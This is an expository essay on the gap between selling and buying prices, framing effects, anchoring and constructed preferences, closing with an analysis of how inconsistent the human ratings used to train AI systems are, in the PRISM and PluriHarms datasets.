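Standard theory allows some gap between selling and buying prices, because an owner is richer than a buyer by one mug. The economist Robert Sugden showed how to work out whether this difference in wealth is enough to explain the observed gap. Suppose the woman sells her mug for $7, her lowest price. By definition, she is now as well off as when she had the mug. Buying it back for $7 would return her to where she started, so $7 is also the most she would now pay for it.

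The only difference between her and the buyer who offers $3 is that she has $7 more. For wealth to explain the gap, then, an extra $7 must raise her buying price by $4, or 57 cents for every extra dollar. In general,

increase in WTP per extra dollar ≈ 1 − WTP/WTA

Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, pointed out how absurd this is for mugs. With a ratio of 3, a woman who won $100 in a lottery would spend $67 of it on mugs. They also noted that, in the literature, willingness to pay rises by about 10% at most when income rises by 10%. It would have to rise by at least 800% to explain the average gaps for the different types of good.

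The choosers support the same conclusion without any calculation, since they were exactly as rich as the sellers.

Wealth could matter more for goods that are hard to replace. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory allows a large gap when a good has few substitutes. A woman who loses her mug can buy another one or drink from a glass, so a few dollars should make up for it. No purchase will replace her health or the view from her window, so she might want a huge sum for losing either, although her wealth limits what she could pay to prevent the loss.

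The high ratios for public goods and health fit this account. Horowitz and McConnell doubted it because, by their formula, people would have to put about 90 cents of every extra dollar towards the public good. The formula is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the shape of a person's utility function, so it doesn't rule out the account for large and irreplaceable goods. The objection is decisive for the mug, because the calculation from $7 and $3 needs no approximation and mugs are easy to replace.

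### Training and experience

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap reflects misconceptions about the experiment. People gain by asking high and offering low in everyday haggling, and they may keep doing so even when the experiment makes stating their true value the best strategy. Plott and Zeiler first reproduced the usual gap with a design like that of Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. They then added detailed instruction in the pricing method, paid practice rounds and anonymity, and the gap for mugs disappeared.

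The earlier token markets only partly answer this. They show that students can follow the procedure when they know exactly what the object is worth to them, but a student who isn't sure what a mug is worth to her could still fall back on a haggling habit.

In 2011, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated Plott and Zeiler's experiment with the same training and anonymity. They found no significant gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) for mugs, but a clear gap for lotteries. Both results matched Plott and Zeiler's own data, which included a persistent gap for lotteries in the practice rounds that their paper had not reported. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, reanalysed data from five of the lotteries and found average WTA/WTP ratios between 1.11 and 2.19.

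Training removed the gap between selling and buying prices for mugs but not for lotteries. This suggests that misunderstanding the procedure is not the whole cause of the gap, and that owning something does not always make people want more for it. The procedure matters, but it is less clear that training reveals the price people had in mind all along, because practice in pricing could also lead them to treat a mug as something to sell.

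Experience in real markets also seems to reduce the gap. John List ran swaps like Knetsch's at sports-card shows in the early 2000s. Inexperienced collectors mostly kept what he gave them, while dealers and frequent traders swapped about as often as standard theory predicts. He later found that experienced traders behaved the same way with mugs and chocolate, which they did not normally trade. In a 2016 study by Tong, List and colleagues, people with trading experience asked less than others when selling consumer goods, but offered similar amounts when buying them.

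The laboratory evidence on repetition is more mixed. Jason Shogren and colleagues found in 1994 that the ratio fell over repeated rounds, for mugs and for contaminated sandwiches. Horowitz and McConnell thought this was the strongest evidence of its kind, but judged the evidence for learning weak overall. Tuncel and Hammitt, who had more studies, found a smaller gap when people had experience valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials.

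Traders may behave this way because they have learned not to think of a sale as a loss, or because they know better what things are worth. People who don't mind parting with things may also be more likely to become traders. Traders may also expect to give up what they receive, although Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect.

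### Four explanations

**Loss aversion.** The owner asks $7 because she feels the loss of the mug more than she would have felt the gain. Loss aversion also explains the swap results, since each student had to give up one item to get the other. It explains why there is no gap for tokens as well. Someone who trades a $5 bill for $6 does not feel the $5 as a loss, because she sees the net gain at once.

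**Caution** may explain the gap between selling and buying prices if people are unsure what a mug is worth to them. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva developed this idea in 2021 as a theory called cautious utility. Suppose someone thinks the mug could be worth anything from $3 to $7 to her. She asks for $7 when selling because she worries about giving up something valuable, and offers $3 when buying because she worries about overpaying. She has no reason for this caution with a token whose cash value she knows. The theory suggests that the gap should shrink as people learn what a good is worth to them, which fits the evidence on experience.

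Older theories of incomplete preferences give much the same result. In these theories, a person can't compare the mug with some sums of money, and she keeps what she has unless she is confident the alternative is better.

**Dislike of a bad deal.** Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick proposed in 2012 that a person can value the mug the same whether or not she owns it and still state different buying and selling prices. Suppose the mug is worth $3 to her and she believes that such mugs cost $7 in the shops. She won't pay more than $3 for it, but she won't sell it for much less than $7, because that would feel like being cheated.

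This explanation predicts that a change in the market price will move selling prices much more than buying prices. Weaver and Frederick tested it by showing people a box of candy with a price tag of either $1.49 or $4.00. The average buying price rose only from $1.20 to $1.54, while the average selling price rose from $1.58 to $2.88.

Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, collected 13 studies in which both buyers and sellers had seen the market price. In all 13, selling prices tended to be closer to the market price than buying prices were. The researchers also ran an experiment at the University of Warwick with a water bottle that the university bookstore sold for £6.99. The median seller wanted £4 and the median buyer offered £1, but buyers and sellers gave very similar answers when asked what water bottles of various kinds cost.

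In a second experiment, Achtypi and colleagues also asked people how good the product was compared with others like it, and used the answers to work out what each person thought a product of that quality should cost. Ownership did not affect this estimate. Sellers asked for roughly the estimated amount, and buyers offered much less. Selling prices in these experiments seem to be largely estimates of a fair market price. If so, they are weak evidence of how much the seller wants the object.

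Knetsch's swap experiment is a problem for this account, though. His mugs cost $4.95 and the chocolate bars about $6, and the students were familiar with both. Swapping a mug for chocolate was a good deal at shop prices, but 89% of the mug owners refused. A dislike of bad deals can raise selling prices, but it may not be the only reason people keep what they own.

**Query theory.** Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan suggested in 2007 that people work out a price by asking themselves a series of questions, and that earlier questions bring more to mind than later ones. An owner first asks why she should keep the mug. The reasons she thinks of make it harder to think of reasons to take the money. A person without a mug starts with the reasons for having the money.

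The theory predicts that changing the order of the questions will change the price, and Johnson, Häubl and Keinan found that it did. They eliminated the endowment effect by getting people to consider the questions in the opposite order, and produced a similar effect in people who owned nothing. Consistent with the theory, Ziv Carmon and Dan Ariely found that buyers of basketball tickets tended to consider the costs of going to the game, while sellers considered its benefits.

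The pen owners' ratings and the water-bottle sellers' beliefs are evidence against the idea that owners come to overrate their possessions. They are weaker evidence against query theory, because a person can rate a pen fairly when asked how attractive it is and still think first of reasons to keep it when someone offers to buy it.

| Explanation | Why she asks $7 | Why she offers $3 | What should shrink the gap |
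|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Giving up the mug feels like a loss | Getting the mug is only a gain | Not treating the sale as a loss |
| Caution | The mug might be worth that much to her | It might be worth only that much | Learning what it is worth to her |
| Dislike of a bad deal | Mugs cost about that much in the shops | That is what it is worth to her | A lower market price |
| Query theory | Reasons to keep the mug come to mind first | Reasons to keep the money come first | Considering the other reasons first |

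All four explanations are consistent with the choosers' behavior. A chooser has no mug to lose, and if she is cautious, she will value the mug at the low end of what it might be worth to her. She isn't selling, so she needn't worry about being cheated, and she has no reason to think first about keeping a mug she doesn't have. The choosers' behavior is good evidence against a wealth effect, but it doesn't show which of the four explanations is right.

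### Comparing people instead of averages

If loss aversion is a single trait that causes both people's dislike of risky bets and the gap between their selling and buying prices, the people who most dislike such bets should also have the largest gaps.

Chapman and colleagues tested this with four surveys of American adults, run by the polling company YouGov. The first covered 2,000 people in early 2015, and the second surveyed 1,465 of them again about six months later. The third and fourth, in 2016 and 2020, each covered 1,000 new people. The 4,000 participants came from samples designed to represent the US population. The researchers paid them according to one or two of their choices, picked at random, so careless answers could cost them money.

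The goods were lottery tickets. One gave a 50% chance of 10,000 points, worth about $10, and a 50% chance of nothing. As sellers, participants received the ticket and chose, at each price on a list, whether to keep it or sell it. As buyers, they received 10,000 points and chose at each price whether to spend some of them on the ticket. Everyone did both tasks for two different tickets, with one task near the beginning of the survey and the other near the end, in random order.

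Lottery tickets make the test fairer to loss aversion than mugs do, because everything at stake is money. If someone's gap for mugs had no connection with her dislike of losing money, a defender of the theory could reply that she has one λ for mugs and another for money.

The researchers measured loss aversion for risk in three ways. First, they estimated λ from ten choices between a gamble and a sure amount, tailoring each question to the previous answers. Second, they asked people what sure amount, positive or negative, was as good as an even chance of gaining or losing a given sum. Third, they asked how large a possible loss people would accept for an equal chance of winning 5,000 points.

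On average, people showed the usual gap, asking for 90% of a ticket's expected value and offering 68% of it. For a ticket worth $5 on average, that is $4.50 and $3.40. But only about 58% of people asked for more than they offered. Another 12% gave the same price twice, and 30% had a reversed gap, offering more than they asked for. Because the price lists were coarse, the true share of people with a reversed gap could be as low as 15%. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain these reversals, since 65% of the people who had a reversed gap for one ticket also had one for the other.

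The size of the gap was not positively related to loss aversion on any of the three measures. The theory predicts a substantial positive figure, but using the ratio of the two prices, the estimates were −0.03, −0.40 and −0.07. The first and last are indistinguishable from zero, and the middle one has the wrong sign. Chapman and colleagues controlled for attitudes to risk, corrected for measurement error, and removed people who had rushed or failed attention checks, but none of these changes produced the predicted relationship.

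They also found that people's selling and buying prices were nearly unrelated. The correlation between the two was −0.08 for each ticket, and −0.11 after correcting for measurement error. The low correlation was not due to random answers, since people who asked a high price for one ticket tended to ask a high price for the other, and the same was true of buying prices. Both prices were also moderately stable over six months.

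The usual models of loss aversion do not easily explain a correlation near zero. In one common model, if people differ only in loss aversion (λ), those with a high λ would ask more to sell a lottery and offer less to buy it, so the correlation should be strongly negative. If people also differ in how much they like lotteries, those who like them would both ask more and offer more, which raises the correlation. The two effects would have to cancel almost exactly to match the result.

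Each price did correlate with answers to questions about risk. In the 2016 survey, the researchers obtained four measures of risk aversion by asking people what sure amount was as good as a gamble. The selling price was closely related to these measures, with correlations as strong as −0.66, but the buying price had almost no relationship with two of them and correlations of only 0.19 and 0.30 with the other two. The buying price correlated most strongly, at −0.45, with risk aversion measured by asking how large a prize would make a gamble as good as a sure amount. Chapman and colleagues think that the first kind of question is in effect a sale, because it starts from a gamble and asks how much money would replace it, and that the second is in effect a purchase. A person's attitude to risk therefore seems to depend on whether she is, in effect, buying or selling.

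### Findings on the other side

Two other teams found the relationship that Chapman and colleagues did not. Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva, who are among Chapman's co-authors, reported in 2019 that Brown University students who were more loss-averse about risk had larger gaps. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann reported a significant positive correlation in 2022, in a study of German non-students that used a physical object.

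The first disagreement may come from differences in who took part. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys, the clearest positive result came from people in the top 5% on a short intelligence test, although only 47 of them had answered the relevant questions. The researchers then surveyed students at the University of Pittsburgh and found a weak positive relationship (0.15) on the measures closest to those in the Brown study, and none on the others. Students at a selective university may be unusual in this respect.

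That doesn't explain the German result. The use of a physical object might, but Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler obtained a different result in a representative German sample, also in 2022. They measured the endowment effect by people's willingness to exchange, and it had no relationship with loss aversion for risk. But their questions about loss aversion were hypothetical, so this is a weaker test than one with real money.

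Loss aversion for risk probably isn't the main cause of the gap in the general population, at least for lotteries. Loss aversion could still explain the gap for mugs if people have a separate λ for mugs. But then nobody could measure that λ with gambles, and the theory would lose the prediction that let researchers test it that way.

Under the other three explanations, the two prices can be unrelated. The lowest and highest values that a cautious person considers do not have to move together, and neither do her own value for a good and its market price. Under query theory, people base the two prices on different thoughts. Chapman and colleagues did not test these explanations against one another. The price-tag experiment is good evidence that people dislike bad deals, and the reordering experiment is good evidence for query theory, so more than one explanation probably applies.

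### Why no single factor converts one price into the other

The assistant cannot reliably estimate the woman's buying price by dividing her selling price by a standard number. Using Horowitz and McConnell's median ratio of 2.60, it would convert her $7 to $2.69, close to the $3 she would actually offer, but using their average for all goods, 7.17, it would get 98 cents. Even for a single type of good, the right number would depend on how much training and experience she had and on how the assistant had asked the question.

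Even if the assistant knew the correct average for mugs, for people like her and for its own way of asking, it would still have trouble with individuals. Dividing a person's selling price by a fixed number gives their buying price only if people who ask for more also offer proportionally more. Chapman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between the two prices, so differences in selling prices account for only about 1% of the variation in buying prices.

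The correlation was higher in other samples, at 0.16 among the Pittsburgh students and 0.13 in the pooled data from five earlier studies. Horowitz and McConnell mention one study with a correlation of 0.35, and the correlation for mugs could differ from that for lottery tickets. But even a correlation of 0.35 would leave about 88% of the variation in buying prices unexplained.

A correction based on each user's λ would work only if loss aversion were related to the gap between selling and buying prices, and Chapman and colleagues did not find that relationship. A sizeable minority of people also offer more to buy than they ask to sell. For them, dividing the selling price by any number above 1 moves the estimate further from their buying price.

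## Framing effects and preferences made up on the spot

The mug owner names two prices because she has the mug in one case and not in the other. People's answers also change when the only difference is how the options are described or how the question is asked. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used "frame" to mean a person's conception of her options and their possible outcomes. That conception depends partly on the problem's wording and partly on her norms and habits. The term now also covers the wording itself and any other circumstance of the choice that changes her answer without changing the outcomes.

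### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example concerns a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. They gave 152 students a choice between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose Program A.

Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose Program C, which has the same outcome as Program A.

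Each student saw only one version, so no one gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman explained the shift as they had explained the answers to their 1979 money problems, with lives saved counted as gains and deaths as losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

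In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and it was similar in the US and elsewhere, and online and in the laboratory. It was about half the original size (0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13), equivalent to a gap of somewhat under 30 percentage points between the two wordings, instead of 50.

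The psychologist David Mandel objected that the two wordings might not mean the same thing, since people could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the Data Colada blog, by making the numbers exact, and still found the framing effect.

Neither program in the disease problem is clearly better, so we can't say which group chose wrongly. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the most popular answer is plainly a mistake. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

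- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the certain loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. This second combination is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

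Changing a single word can also change people's answers. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans answered "no" when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% answered "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found an even larger effect, significant in 97% of their samples.

### Choosing and pricing

Changing how people are asked for a preference can reverse it, even when the options are described the same way. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, made up pairs of bets with roughly equal average payoffs. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. They had 173 students choose a bet from each pair. About an hour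 later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

The students chose the safe bet about half the time. When they did, they usually priced the long shot higher afterward, and 127 of them did so every time. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students who reversed had reported preferences just as strong as those of students who didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the pattern.

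Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the two possible wins predicted which bet students priced higher (correlation 0.55) but not which one they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected choices but not prices.

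Reversals were less common in that second experiment, which used buying prices. Students selling a long shot had asked $3.56 more than its average payoff, while students buying one offered about the average payoff. So the endowment effect adds to these reversals, but 46 of the 66 buyers still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other.

Fourteen more students played for real money, after long instructions and with reminders of their earlier answers. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. One student, whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed afterwards, chose the safe bet on all three occasions. He priced it at 400 points each time and priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His prices for the long shot varied, but each was at least 100 points above his price for the safe bet, so random error is a poor explanation.

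An assistant that treated his prices as his true preferences would give up his safe bet and 100 points to get him the long shot. If then offered the choice, he would swap the long shot back for the safe bet and end up 100 points poorer. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that gamblers in Las Vegas made the same kind of reversal, even with bets that lose money on average.

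### Judging options together and apart

People's preference between two options may also reverse depending on whether they see the options separately or together. In experiments by Hsee (1998), people who each saw only one option valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one. They judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set that had the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. They also thought a person who gave a $45 scarf was more generous than a person who gave a $55 coat. These preferences reversed when people saw both options together.

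Hsee's explanation is that people judging an option by itself rely on whatever is easy to evaluate. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full.

Comparing options side by side seems right for the ice cream, but it is less obviously right in an experiment that Hsee and three colleagues discussed in 1999. People judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. Those who judged one candidate at a time favoured the one with the clean record, while those who compared them favoured the one with more jobs. The comparison may have helped people see how much 4,000 more jobs matter, or it may have distracted them from the conviction.

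Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Hsee's studies and confirmed that people who see one option at a time often favour the lesser one. The effects ranged from 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations, against 0.70 to 0.97 in the original studies. The researchers found weaker support for the seemingly obvious claim that people prefer the greater option when they see both. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) summarises these results.

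A thumbs up or down on one of an AI's answers is a separate judgment and a choice between two answers is a joint one, so the two kinds of label could rank the same pair of answers differently.

### Constructed preferences

If the student had a settled preference between the bets, then his choices, his prices or both fail to reflect it. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no such preference and construct one while they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. A request for a price brings the possible winnings to mind, while a choice makes the odds more prominent, so the student forms a different preference in each case.

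People don't make up all their preferences on the spot. A mug owner would sell her mug for $100 but not for a penny, however the question was asked. The idea that people construct their preferences when asked is most plausible when the options are unfamiliar, close in value or hard to compare.

It is hard to tell from answers to two differently worded questions whether someone has a latent preference that frames distort or no latent preference at all, because the pair of answers could be the same in either case. A better test would be to see whether something plainly irrelevant to an option's value can determine what people say the option is worth.

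### Coherent arbitrariness

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports a test of this with 55 business students at MIT. The students saw six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it for a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases.

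The fifth of students with the highest digits were willing to pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest were willing to pay $16. Psychologists call a number that pulls answers towards it an anchor. The prices were arbitrary, but their order made sense, since over 95% of the students priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

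Ariely and colleagues explain this with a student whose number ends in 25. She might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her preferences don't settle whether she would buy the ordinary wine for $25, but she has to answer, and she happens to say yes. If the ordinary wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, so her later prices follow from that first answer. They will be complete and transitive, so a developer who checked them for consistency would find nothing wrong.

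The students might just have been unsure what keyboards cost in the shops, so the researchers turned to something without a market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. After hearing it for 30 seconds, one group considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and another group considered the same question for 50 cents. Both groups then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear noises of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them had not closed after nine rounds.

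People's first answers also continued to affect the prices they gave after they saw new anchors. In another experiment, people considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three different noises, in either rising or falling order. For the last noise, those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although everyone had by then considered all three amounts.

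When people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, the anchor made no difference, which counts against the most radical reading. They seem to have had a fairly stable dislike of the noise but no stable way to price it. If this is generally true, an assistant can trust how people rank things more than the amounts they attach to them, although the reversals between choosing and pricing show that rankings aren't always reliable either.

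### How well anchoring replicates

Later experiments have found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), gave students at the University of California, Los Angeles random numbers from a computer as anchors. Students with the highest numbers would pay about $28 for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest about $31. The anchor had a significant effect on selling prices for only one product in six, and it had no effect for lotteries.

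Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran new experiments and did find an effect. When they pooled these with earlier experiments, the average correlation between the anchor and willingness to pay was 0.27, and raising the anchor by a dollar raised willingness to pay by about 23 cents. Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment was the only one in the pool without an effect. Differences in recruitment, cover story and the source of the random number did not explain why, though its anchors covered less of the range of prices that students would consider.

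In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found almost exactly the same average across 53 studies of buying and selling prices. Paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference. A correlation of 0.27 means the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in prices.

Some of the more surprising results have not held up in replications. Yoon and colleagues mention a failed attempt in 2014 to replicate the noise experiment. Another early study suggested that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring* reports that a 2020 replication did not find this effect, although ordinary anchoring worked well in the same study. It seems that people have to think about a number before it affects the prices they give.

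If the 2003 experiment were the only evidence, I would say that people have almost no idea what a keyboard is worth to them.

The later evidence supports the more modest conclusion that prices are partly arbitrary but vary mostly for other reasons, possibly including what people actually like.

### Whether practice uncovers a preference

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the opposite of Slovic's thesis. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. On this view, their first answers are impulsive, and framing effects should fade as they learn. The mug experiments in which training removed the gap between buying and selling prices fit this account, as do the experienced traders who swapped goods freely. Fudenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that people with enough experience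 of ordinary goods may have fairly fixed preferences for them.

But people's answers can become stable without reflecting a preference they already had. Ariely and colleagues also had groups of six to eight people bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise. Over nine rounds, bids moved closer together within each group, but not between groups that had seen different anchors. Listeners earned an average of 59 cents per noise in the groups that had first considered $1, and 8 cents in the groups that had first considered 10 cents.

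To support Plott, studies have to show that practice leads people who start from different anchors or frames to the same answer, not just that it makes them consistent. The auctions are a poor test of whether this eventually happens, because they lasted about 25 minutes, while a sports-card dealer may have years of experience. The trading studies include experienced dealers, but people who became dealers may have been different from the start.

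### What people infer from the wording

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a change of frame often gives people new information. Even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, a speaker's choice between them is a clue to what she thinks. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears those words can reasonably guess that it was full before. Similarly, an official who talks about the 200 people a program will save may seem to be recommending it.

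On this view, people who respond to a frame may be reasoning well about the speaker. Li and colleagues' results partly support this view. The average correlation was 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product, such as a price that another buyer had paid, and 0.21 for openly random ones. The information in relevant anchors could explain that difference, but information doesn't easily explain why random numbers have any effect. However, Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants considered their Social Security number informative.

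People may also infer advice from the way an assistant words a question. If the assistant asks a mug's owner whether she is sure she wants to part with it, she may take the question as advice to keep the mug.

### Framing without a mistake

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally have different preferences under two frames even when she knows both describe the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess's will than fail his fleet, and he would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. He knows that following the goddess's will means murdering his daughter. Each description of the act brings out something that matters to him, and Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon need not be making a mistake.

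This conflicts with Tversky and Kahneman's view of rational choice. They compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape. The taller of two mountains should not become the shorter one when we walk round to the other side. A defender of that view could reply that Agamemnon should put all his reasons into one description and then decide.

The reply works well for the disease problem, because someone who has read that 200 people will live and 400 will die has nothing left to consider. It works even better for the pair of gambles, where everyone chose correctly after seeing the totals. It is less convincing for Agamemnon, who already has the full description and is still torn. Bermúdez's argument therefore seems strongest for choices between values that are hard to weigh against each other, and it does little to defend the choices people usually make in laboratory studies.

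### Five causes of a changed answer

Suppose the mug owner tells her assistant in spring that she would sell the mug for $7, and in summer the assistant records an answer of $5. The change could have any of five causes.

| Cause | Example | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | She meant $7 and typed $5 | When the assistant repeats the question, her answers scatter around $7 |
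| No opinion | She has never thought about selling the mug and names any number that comes to mind | Irrelevant numbers easily move her answer, and she picks "I don't know" if she can |
| Frame effect | The assistant first asked what she would need to give up the mug, and later what price to put in the listing | Her answer returns to $7 when the assistant returns to the first wording |
| Disagreement between people | Her husband answered in summer from their shared account | Each person's answers are steady once the assistant separates them |
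| Real change of mind | She has bought a mug she likes better | She answers $5 under both wordings and stands by it when she sees her old answer |

The disease problem illustrates two of these. Among students who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain program and 28% chose the gamble. They all read the same words, so the split may be ordinary disagreement. But disagreement can't explain why only 22% of a similar group, who read about deaths instead, chose the certain program.

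Having no opinion is the hardest cause to separate from a framing effect, because a person without an opinion will also respond to frames, but almost anything else will change her answer too. She may not even know whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the researchers who ran the noise experiments, questions whether people can always tell if a familiar experience is pleasant.

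Repeating a question is an imperfect test because people remember what they said. If the owner made up her $7 on the spot in spring, she may repeat it from then on, and it will look like a settled preference. Ariely and colleagues could detect arbitrary first answers only because they gave different people different anchors. The assistant can't make that comparison because it has only one user, who can give only one first answer.

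## How unstable the judgments used to train AI are

Developers who train AI systems collect judgments from many people, and some of them rate the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. Researchers can use these repeats to measure how often annotators contradict themselves.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried this with two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI models' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. The researchers used software to score how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 for identical prompts, and paired similar prompts that the same person had rated. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

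By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

The software used to produce the PRISM figure matched prompts and ignored the answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. Someone who gives different scores to two different answers isn't contradicting herself. In an appendix, the researchers counted again at the same threshold and found 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. That share is nearly the same whether the prompts are loosely similar (a similarity score of 0.6) or identical. If it measured people changing their minds about the same content, it should fall as the content becomes more alike.

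The best PRISM evidence is 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

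These cases show that large reversals happen but not how often, because the researchers didn't count the identical answers that people scored consistently. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed a preference on the spot in 14. They based this sorting partly on content. They assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as showing no real opinion.

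### The same request in different words

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers themselves say that four of those pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, the first prompt is about how a school records grades, and the second is about what personal details the school keeps. A 15-point gap may be the right response to such a pair, but it is counted as an inconsistency in the 36% figure.

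The other three pairs contain much the same request in different words. On these, 71% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
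| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individuals disagreed with themselves about as often on the app as on the reactor. On the app, their ratings moved in both directions and the changes nearly cancelled out, as random errors would. On the reactor, however, the second wording lowered the average rating by 15 points, as a framing effect would, and one person rated the first wording 100 and the second 0.

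One researcher decided whether the prompts in each pair were equivalent. One of the app prompts includes an assurance that nobody will exploit the flaws, while the other is a request for detailed steps, so an annotator who finds the second more harmful may be responding to a difference in meaning rather than framing. The reactor prompts are closer in meaning, which leaves that pair as the main evidence of a framing effect in the dataset.

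Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of prompts. Only one pair produced a statistically significant shift. Two participants (about 13%) gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

### Harm verdicts that flip

*Position* found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. *Position* grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. People above the median on this measure counted as inconsistent. They rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so removing them makes the remaining group stricter.

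But an annotator's ratings can vary across prompts without being inconsistent. Suppose one annotator gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm, and another gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a question about warning signs. The second annotator's ratings vary more, but she may be more discerning, and she might give the same scores if asked again. The result is therefore good evidence that harm verdicts depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but much weaker evidence that unstable annotators are distorting those verdicts.

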